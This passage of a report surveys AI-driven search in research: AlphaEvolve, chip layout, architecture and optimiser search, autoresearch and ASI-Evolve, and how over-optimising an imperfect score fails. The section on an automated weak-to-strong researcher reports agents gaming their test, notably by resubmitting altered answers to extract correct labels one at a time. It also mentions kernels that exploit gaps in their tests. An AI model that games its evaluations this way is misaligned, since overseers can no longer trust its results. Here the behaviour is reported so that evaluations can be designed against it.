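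With fewer proposals, engineers can use more computing to evaluate each one. FunSearch needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, whereas AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a candidate. Many AI research experiments exceed the first limit but fit within the second.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it for about 20 per cent. Some of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. On Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, it lowered the best known bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The matches may be better evidence of generality than the improvements, because one system reached the level of specialists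 in several fields, usually from a simple or random starting point. But the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano helped by suggesting most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advising on how to state them.

### A disputed baseline in chip design

An accurate score can measure how good a design is, but showing that a new search method works better than an old one also requires a fair comparison between them. A long dispute over chip layout centred on whether the comparison was fair.

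In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that they had trained a program to arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program according to the rewards its choices earn. They said the program took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an independent assessment based on the code Google had released, after rebuilding the missing parts. They compared the method with others and found that it often did worse than simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs.

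Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in 2024 that this was not a fair test of their method. The critics had not first trained the program on other chips, which the Google team considered essential, and had given it much less computing power. That year *Nature* published an addendum in which the team explained the training on other chips and named the method AlphaChip. The team also released a pre-trained version of the program.

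Both objections are reasonable. Google did use the layouts in several generations of TPU, so they were good enough to manufacture, but a well-tuned older search might have produced equally good layouts without reinforcement learning. Settling that would require comparing the methods on the same modern chips with the same computing budget, but the TPU designs are secret. The score was also less exact than a kernel's running time, because the program learned from quick estimates of wire length and crowding instead of measurements of a finished chip.

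AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel has a clearer baseline, because engineers timed its rule against the existing one on the same chips. But that comparison shows only that the new rule is faster. To show whether an evolutionary search with language models was necessary, Google would also have to publish what a simpler search achieves with the same budget.

### Later results and outside users

A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Dean says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into the chip, but the company gives no figures for the power or area saved. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory, whereas people had spent months on the earlier rules. Its changes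 to Spanner, a Google database, reduced the extra data that the database writes to storage by 20 per cent.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. Customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, and can run the evaluator on their own machines (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). The payments company Klarna says it doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. FM Logistic reports that its warehouse routes are now 10.4 per cent more efficient. The software company JetBrains says its engineers still write the benchmark, review the code and decide what to release.

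This is useful evidence that the method works outside Google, and that it can speed up a training pipeline other than Gemini's. But the figures come from customers Google chose to feature, and the company doesn't say how many others tried the system and gained nothing. The doubling at Klarna and the 1 per cent saving at Google are also weak evidence of which search was stronger, because the starting points were very different and Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement.

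Two of the customers used AlphaEvolve to write domain models, the task that sceptics expect to hold people back. The chemicals company BASF says that it had tried several times to build a working model of its supply network and failed, and that AlphaEvolve produced an accurate one. Pebble, which runs AI models on GPUs, wanted to predict how fast the models would run. Its existing formula corrected every prediction by the same factor, 0.8. AlphaEvolve found a more detailed formula that reduced the error by 56 per cent. Both companies had already collected records to check a model's predictions against, much as AlphaFold had an archive of measured proteins, so AlphaEvolve could search for a model that fitted the data.

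People still have to write the evaluator, and reports differ on how long that takes. Google DeepMind says that most of its mathematical experiments took a few hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts put significant effort over many months into finding the constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. The two reports can both be right if the problems differ. Checking whether spheres overlap takes a few lines of code, but researchers often realise what they should have asked for only after seeing a useless answer that meets the stated conditions.

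InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, similarly says that teams using the general release have to write a scoring program that covers every property they care about, because the search will exploit whatever the program doesn't measure. A well-known example is kernels that pass their tests by exploiting gaps in them.

### How general these optimisers are

Google used AlphaEvolve on schedules, kernels, circuits and geometry without building a new search method for each. Agrawal and colleagues built a more general system, optimize_anything, which treats any text as a candidate solution, including instructions for a language model and the code of an AI agent. Their claim that optimize_anything matches or beats specialised tools depends heavily on what they compared it with.

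| Task | Compared with | Result | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data between cloud providers | Standard shortest-path routing | 40.2% cheaper | $52, including the next task |
| Choosing between cheap and reliable machines to meet a deadline | A simple rule | 7.8% cheaper | See above |
| 31 GPU kernels | PyTorch, a standard AI library | 87% at least as fast, 25% at least a fifth faster | $140 |
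| Packing 26 circles into a square | OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve | Total radius 2.63598 against 2.6307 | $3.18 against $6.85 |
| An agent that solves ARC-AGI visual puzzles | A ten-line agent that calls the model once | 89.5% solved against 32.5% | $145 |

The circle-packing test is the fairest of these, because both systems used the same language model and OpenEvolve had more attempts, 200 against 63. The result also beats AlphaEvolve's published one, by less than one part in ten thousand. The other two baselines are weaker, since shortest-path routing ignores most of what makes cloud transfers expensive and few developers would stop at a ten-line agent. The 40 per cent saving and the 57-point rise therefore show that the search can greatly improve a simple starting program, but not that it beats a skilled engineer with a week to spend on the same problem.

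On a set of 56 numerical problems, with 8,000 tests per problem, optimize_anything beat Optuna, a popular program for tuning numerical settings, on 7, lost on 9 and tied on 40. Agrawal and colleagues also report that it won on 7 of 10 problems, but they had selected those ten because Optuna does poorly on them when it can test only 2,000 candidates. A system that writes a new solver for each problem was therefore about as good as a fixed numerical method overall, and better on some problems for which the fixed method was badly suited. The no-free-lunch theorem would suggest roughly this result, although it doesn't strictly apply to 56 problems that somebody chose. The result is still respectable for a system that wasn't designed specifically for numerical problems.

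Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether progress on one problem helps with another, as the case for a great speed-up assumes. They optimised 20 randomly chosen kernels separately, then all together, so that a trick found for one was available for the rest. The search matched PyTorch's speed on 50 per cent of the kernels when it optimised them separately and on 90 per cent when it optimised them together. The share that were at least 20 per cent faster than PyTorch stayed at 15 per cent, so sharing helped the weakest kernels most.

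Sharing made the results worse for circles. The total radius for 26 circles was 2.6360 when the search worked on that problem alone, but 2.5973 when it worked on 11 different numbers of circles together. The best arrangement changes unpredictably with each added circle, so what the search learns on one number of circles hurts its results on the next. Kernels for the same chip have much more in common, since they all move data through the same memory. Many tasks in AI research also share hardware and code, so there is some reason to expect gains on one to carry over to others.

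Much of the system's advantage comes from information besides the score, such as compiler errors, timings and pictures. When Agrawal and colleagues withheld this information and shared progress among kernels, none of the kernels beat PyTorch by 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent with it. People using the system need to know less about search methods, but Agrawal and colleagues note that somebody who knows the field still has to decide which information to return.

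Redesigning the ARC-AGI agent is the task closest to AI research, because the search changed an AI system instead of a supporting program. It turned a ten-line agent into one of more than 300 lines that guesses a rule, writes code for it, tests the code and repairs it up to twice. The search cost $145, of which $144 went on running the candidate agents and 70 cents on the language model's proposals. Making the proposals free would therefore have cut the bill by less than half of 1 per cent, as the earlier calculation for a perfect search would suggest, although a better proposer could still save money by needing fewer attempts.

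These methods are also spreading beyond the largest companies. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that can run on language models anyone can download. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems, and beat two other open systems on 6 of 9 when all three had the same budget. Wei Dai's worry about careless users applies more strongly to a method that anyone can copy, though a user still needs an evaluator for whatever they want to build.

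### When a proof replaces a test

Tests can miss mistakes even when the score is precise. During the FlashAttention search, AlphaEvolve compared each new version with the original on random inputs. If a version were wrong on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the error. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

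A proof can give the same assurance without experts having to read it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. If people have stated the theorem correctly, a search that has to produce a Lean proof can't succeed with an argument that merely looks convincing.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a claim that shows why that condition matters: the matrix multiplication exponent can't be lower than 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and columns, so its exponent is 3. Strassen's method reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had reached about 2.37. The exponent was already known to be at least 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found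 the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI had announced in October that methods exist with exponents as close to 9/4 as anyone likes.

An unnamed OpenAI model wrote the paper, which argues by contradiction. If people could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4, they could compress networks that check each of many separate lists for a repeated item. The compressed networks would be smaller than an established limit allows, so the faster method can't exist.

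OpenAI also published a Lean proof, but according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), it covers only methods that never divide, while the paper claims the result for methods with division as well. That wider claim rests on the written argument. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* adds that the paper has had no independent review, and that OpenAI warns that some manuscripts in the collection may contain problems. Kasanmascheff also mentions a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result. The Lean proof is a good reason to take OpenAI's claim more seriously, but mathematicians should treat the full result as unconfirmed until they have checked it.

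The prospect of proving any exponent above 2 surprised the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson more than the number 2.25 did. It is very hard to prove that no clever method exists, which is also why P versus NP remains open. If the proof holds up, it would be impressive evidence that AI systems can contribute to mathematics. It would also limit one kind of improvement that an optimiser might look for.

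None of this makes AI models train faster. The November result is a limit and contains no new method. The October result concerns methods, but IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) points out that the exponent describes what happens as matrices become infinitely large. At practical sizes, fixed overhead, memory access and chip design also matter.

If a new method multiplies two n × n matrices using K × n^2.25 multiplications, where K is a constant, it needs fewer than the school method's n^3 only when n is larger than K^(4/3). If K is 1,000, that threshold is 10,000 rows, which is within the range that AI developers use. If K is a million, the threshold is 100 million rows, and one such matrix would fill 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per number. These thresholds count only multiplications, but chips often spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. AlphaEvolve made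 Gemini's kernel 23 per cent faster by changing how the work was divided into tiles, without changing the underlying mathematics.

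## Results where the score is a small training run

New architectures and mixes of training data are harder to score than kernels, because scoring them requires training a model. Researchers normally use a small model's error as a proxy score, and have run searches of this kind for about ten years.

### Searching for network designs

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. Their controller network described each image-recognition network as a list of choices, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer. They trained each network on 45,000 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection and tested it on 5,000 others. The accuracy determined the controller's reward, so the controller gradually shifted towards choices that had produced accurate networks.

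The search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at once. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says it took two weeks, which would be about 31 years on a single GPU. The best design misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test images, 0.09 percentage points fewer than the previous best network of a similar kind, although another network designed by people reached 3.46 per cent. Zoph and Le also searched for recurrent cells, the units that some language models apply to each word in turn, and found one that clearly beat earlier cells on a standard collection of text.

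In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested whether the sophisticated search methods that followed outperformed random search. They drew designs at random and stopped training the poor ones early. On CIFAR-10, their best network had an error of 2.85 per cent, against 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading search method. The two were also nearly equal on text. A stronger method, DARTS, still beat random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none gave enough information to reproduce its results exactly. Ten reported only the best network found.

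Random search does well when people have already filled the search space with good designs. If 1 per cent of designs are good enough, 300 random draws have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Researchers had spent years working out which building blocks suit images and text, and the searches mostly rearranged those blocks. This is good evidence for the sceptics' view that much of the work goes into defining the problem.

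In 2017, while these searches were getting a lot of attention, researchers at Google designed the transformer by hand. Nearly all large language models now use this architecture, which compares all the words in a passage with one another instead of processing them in order. A search over recurrent cells could not have found it, however many GPUs it used, because every candidate in that space processes one word at a time.

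### Searching for learning rules

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) tried a much wider search space. The search started from empty programs, changed them at random and kept those that learned best on simple tasks. It arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent without anyone supplying either idea. When researchers started it from an existing learning method, it added refinements that suited the task, including one similar to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. The search showed that random changes to code, filtered by performance, can produce effective learning methods. But people already knew these methods, so it gave AI researchers little they could use.

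Lion, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, was more useful. (AI researchers call such rules optimisers too, but "update rule" avoids confusing them with the search that finds them.) Google researchers found Lion by searching over programs, as *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes. At each step it changes a weight w to

w − η × (sign(m) + λw),

where m is a running average of recent gradients, η sets the size of the step and λ pulls weights towards zero. Since the sign is either +1 or −1 (or occasionally 0), a steep slope and a gentle one move a weight equally far. Adam, the standard update rule, stores two running averages for every weight, whereas Lion stores one. For a model with a billion weights and four bytes per number, that saves 4 gigabytes of memory.

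Lion matched or beat Adam at training language models, although the researchers found that some improvements were small or not statistically significant. Programs performed very differently on the small tasks used for the search than on the larger tasks that mattered, so the researchers added steps to select and simplify the best programs.

Google uses Lion in the model that predicts which search adverts people will click, but Lion doesn't appear to have displaced Adam more widely. For example, the small language model that many researchers used for automated experiments in 2026 trains with Muon and AdamW, two update rules designed by people. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a review, says that the abrupt jump in the sign function can stop some models from settling on good weights, and describes a smoother version intended to fix this.

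*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced a rule using signs, so the idea is probably not a fluke. But that search scored each rule on training runs of only 500 steps, and the winner reacts more strongly to recent gradients than Adam does, which may help mainly in short runs. The paper leaves longer runs for later work.

### An agent that edits training code

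In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently, released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits a file of about 630 lines that defines and trains a small language model. The agent trains the model for exactly five minutes, measures its error on text kept out of training, and keeps the change if the error falls. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they sped up the training of a larger, though still fairly small, model by 11 per cent.

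Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automatic tuning of machine-learning systems, which large companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the old architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison" because his agent could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and use the internet.

The agent's changes give the critics some support. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes the changes from a shorter run, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. Most adjusted a number, such as a learning rate or the length of the warm-up at the start of training, which ordinary tuning software can do. The agent also halved the amount of text the model processes per step, so that the model could take more steps in five minutes. That could easily be a poor choice for a run that lasts months.

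Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's code, chose a range for each, and gave nine search methods 24 hours of GPU time, repeating each search three times. The error is the number of bits used to encode each byte of unseen text. TPE is a conventional tuning method. Centaur combines CMA-ES, another conventional method, with a language model that proposes 30 per cent of the candidates.

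| Method | Average best error | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 | – |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent editing code, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE and the agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 effectively tied, because the gap between them is about a tenth of the variation between repeated searches. The objection is therefore correct for this task, since ordinary tuning would have gained about as much. But the combination beat both, which suggests that the language model contributed something the tuner lacked. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to run the language models, which favours the methods that use them.

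A task that depends more on the choice of architecture might favour agents. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents looked for the best way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94 per cent of the differences in performance, and hyperparameter tuning explained 6 per cent. After 50 experiments, the agents had scored 0.985, against 0.965 for random search.

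This shows that architecture mattered more than tuning on that task, but is weaker evidence that agents search better than conventional software. The agents mostly chose among six ways to extract features from the video and five ways to process them over time, and a conventional tuner can also choose from a list. Li attributes most of the improvement over the whole project to fixing four bugs. The scores are hard to interpret because Li reports 0.9245 for the best design but figures above 0.98 in the comparison with random search.

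### Architectures, data and training algorithms

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applied LLM-driven evolutionary search to larger parts of AI research. The system starts with notes from published papers and adds a language model that reads the full results of each experiment and records lessons for later rounds.

In the first project, the system looked for a better version of DeltaNet, an architecture that handles long texts more efficiently than a transformer. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work in a transformer's main step but only doubles it in DeltaNet. Over 1,773 rounds, the system trained models of about 20 million weights, then retested the promising designs at 340 million. At that size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues scaled five designs up to 1.3 billion weights and trained each on 100 billion tokens.

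All five still beat DeltaNet's average of 51.04 per cent over 16 tests, by between 0.07 and 0.97 points. Mamba2, a well-known human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points, so the largest gain is nearly three times as big. The smallest gain is too small to mean much. About half of the 105 designs came mainly from ideas in the published papers, and Xu and colleagues class only 6.6 per cent as novel. They also say the system doesn't write optimised kernels for its designs, so a design that learns more from the same data might still take longer to train.

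In the second project, the system wrote rules for cleaning training text. A full training run for every set of rules would have been too slow, so a language model rated 50 pairs of original and cleaned documents from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues then trained models of 3 billion weights to check the final result. Cleaning raised the average over 18 tests from 40.17 to 44.13, compared with 42.42 for the best rival dataset. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, the score rose from 27 to 46 per cent. Guessing gets 25 per cent, so the model trained on the original text did barely better than chance. Some other scores fell slightly, including one for common-sense reasoning.

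In the third, the system looked for a better way to train models by reinforcement learning. It searched with a model of 4 billion weights and found ten that beat GRPO, a widely used method. When Xu and colleagues used a model of 14 billion weights, three of the ten were significantly better in every subject tested. The best raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20 to 31.67 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so that is three or four more correct answers. A rise from 45.9 to 51.0 per cent on a much larger set of olympiad problems is more convincing.

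These results suggest that search can do more than tune details. Better training data and methods are central to AI research, and the gains held up on models several times larger than those used in the search, though even the largest of these were small by the standards of 2026.

### An automated alignment researcher

Anthropic's researchers gave agents an open problem in AI alignment: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by how much of the gap in performance it closed:

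score = (method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task about which chatbot reply people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Some of the agents' successful ideas came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because they tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues admit that this made the test part of the search.

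The agents found several ways to get high scores without solving the problem. One agent changed its answer to a single test question and submitted everything again. If the score rose, the new answer was right, so the agent could extract the correct labels one at a time. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they didn't need either model's judgement. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

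Wen and colleagues tried two of the ideas on new data. The best one worked for both mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They also tried a different idea, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiments, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they were extracting the model's preferences badly, but admit that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

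They conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't cheat. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reaches a similar view. AI systems improve themselves most reliably when a program can check the result, as with formal proofs, and least reliably when a model judges its own work. Nearly all the papers work towards a fixed score that people chose. Chen and colleagues add that a better check wouldn't determine which problems are worth checking. They can only survey what companies publish, so they may have missed the most advanced work.

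These results are roughly what the sceptics predicted, but the agents did more than some of them would have thought possible. In 2013, one sceptic thought software was useless for coming up with hypotheses. Here the agents came up with plenty of good ones, and people found it harder to write a score that measured what they wanted.

### Scaling laws as domain models

A gain on a small model matters for frontier AI only if it survives in a large one. Developers predict this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to a series of small training runs. A common form is

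error = E + A × C^(−b),

where C is the computing used for training and E is the error that no amount of training removes. Developers train models of several sizes, find the values of A, b and E that fit the results, and read off the error for a much larger C. For transformers, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at about 0.093, which means that ten times as much computing removes about 19 per cent of the error above E.

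A scaling law is therefore a domain model of training, and it can be wrong in the same way as a model of turbulence. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used one to work out how developers should divide extra computing between a larger model and more data, and concluded that they should favour larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both equally, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. The two rules give similar results at that size but differ more as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 a developer following the older rule would have needed 3.7 times as much computing as one following Chinchilla to get the same result.

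Scaling laws also show when a search on small runs will pick the wrong candidate. If a new method lowers A and leaves b alone, it saves the same proportion of computing at every size, so a small run is a good guide to larger ones. If it changes b, its advantage grows or shrinks with size. Suppose the removable error is C^(−0.08) with an old method and 1.05 × C^(−0.10) with a new one, where C = 1 is the computing used by one small run.

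| Computing, in small runs | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

A search that tests only at the smallest size would reject the new method, even though the old method would need 17 times as much compute to match it at the largest size.

Karpathy suggests that agents tune small models and test the best ideas on larger and larger ones. This filters out ideas that work only on small models, but it would also reject the new method in the table, which fails at the first stage. ASI-Evolve's search for architectures has the same weakness, because a design had to beat DeltaNet at 20 million weights to go further. Developers could instead test every candidate at sizes 1, 10 and 100 and compare the slopes. Each candidate would then take 111 times as much computing as one small test, so a budget for 1,110 small tests would cover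 only ten candidates.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Whether this matters in practice depends on how many important improvements behave like the new method in the table. Gundlach and colleagues studied past algorithmic improvements in language models, which an earlier study had estimated made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two each. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older recurrent network, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at that scale.

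They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a fairly high error to 29 times at a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to the amount of computing that developers typically used for notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. Measured in logarithms, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of the total.

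The estimate is a very long extrapolation. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and their smaller runs used about a million times less computing than the 2023 level they extrapolate to. Better-tuned LSTMs might have kept up for longer. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured, so the general conclusion is more secure than the figure of 352.

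Most of the ordinary improvements saved about the same proportion of computing at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested, so small runs should be good at finding more of them. But more than a decade of such improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Developers of notable models have increased their computing by about 4.1 times a year, or tenfold in about 20 months.

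A search scored on small training runs would have chosen the transformer, which was already well ahead of the LSTM on small models, but it would not have shown how valuable the transformer would become. Coming up with the transformer was harder. The searches of 2016 could not have done it, though a language model that can propose any program might. Small runs would be a much worse guide to methods that do worse than their rivals on small models but better on large ones. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, because researchers tend to drop them.

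*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out what this could mean if AI systems took over AI research. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Economists usually assume that capability is A × T, so algorithms ten times better give ten times the capability. If algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, an extreme version of the formula is

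capability = min(A, T) × T.

With T = 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until developers get more compute. So if automated researchers suddenly produced many better algorithms, capability would rise much less than the usual formula predicts.

The same paper offers another explanation of the history. Perhaps developers found methods that work well at large scale because they kept getting more compute and looked for ways to use it. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found methods that do more with a fixed amount, and automated researchers could still look for those. This is plausible, and we can't rule it out from the historical record because compute grew throughout the period. But many university researchers had small budgets all along, so they had good reason to look for methods that help small models.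 The modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale suggest that such methods are scarce or hard for people to find.

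## What happens when a strong search meets an imperfect score

Someone who tries 1,000 training recipes on a small model and keeps the one with the lowest error is selecting partly for good recipes and partly for lucky runs. The more recipes they try, the more luck the winner has probably had. Consistently small errors in a score make a search less efficient, but rare, enormous errors can make it useless.

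### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. Their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average, although the option is worth zero.

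The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the best option then tends to win on merit. (In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for this after finding an error in their simulation, but the pattern survived.)

In a search, the candidates usually do differ in value. Suppose that a candidate's true value V and the error X in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is V + X, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The general rule for the average true value of a candidate with score u is

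u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner is worth about 2.3. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

Searching harder therefore still helps, but the true value of the best-scoring candidate rises only half as fast as its score. With an exact score, the same searcher would find a candidate worth 3.4 after trying only about 2,000, so the error makes the search roughly 500 times as long.

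Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means halving every score. This corrects how good people expect the winner to be, but it doesn't change which candidate wins, because every score shrinks by the same proportion. The winner can change when some tests are more reliable than others. A candidate that scores 4 on a quick test with an error variance of 1 has an estimated true value of about 2. One that scores 3 on a careful test with an error variance of 0.25 has an estimated true value of about 2.4, so it is the better choice. Making this adjustment requires knowing how large the errors are.

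### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose the evaluator has a bug, but everything else stays the same. One candidate in 10,000 triggers the bug and scores 1,000, whatever its true value.

| Candidates tried | Chance that the bug picks the winner | Winner's average true value | The same without the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
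| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 | 3.4 |

The search's results improve until it covers roughly 1,000 candidates and then get worse. Among a million candidates, about 100 trigger the bug in the score and one of them is ranked first, so the result is no better than a candidate picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If V and X are independent, and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then

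E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If the error in the score has a heavy enough tail, candidates that pass a higher and higher threshold end up no better than the average candidate, because a huge score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge true value. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the passing candidates instead grows without limit. A bug that always gives 1,000 isn't strictly heavy-tailed, since it has a maximum, but it has the same effect as a heavy-tailed error on any search that can find it.

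When developers train a language model on human preferences, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model occasionally gave a strange answer that earns a reward of a million. A new model that gives this answer once in 10,000 replies gains 100 points of average reward while behaving almost exactly as before.

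They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, networks that predict which answers people will prefer. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. A targeted search found strings with higher rewards, but the language model was so unlikely to write them that exploiting them would have required a large KL divergence for a gain of a few hundredths of a point. This is moderately reassuring about those reward models. However, light-tailed rewards don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and the assumption that errors are independent of true value probably fails in practice. An evaluator that runs code might also make much larger errors than a reward model.

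### Measurements of over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true value rises and falls as a search gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, then used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

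They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself to earn more reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain R in the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

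The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. Gains come faster with a larger α and run out sooner with a larger β. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, where the gain is 1.25. By d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, the gain has fallen back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, so the test included data they hadn't seen when they chose the formula.

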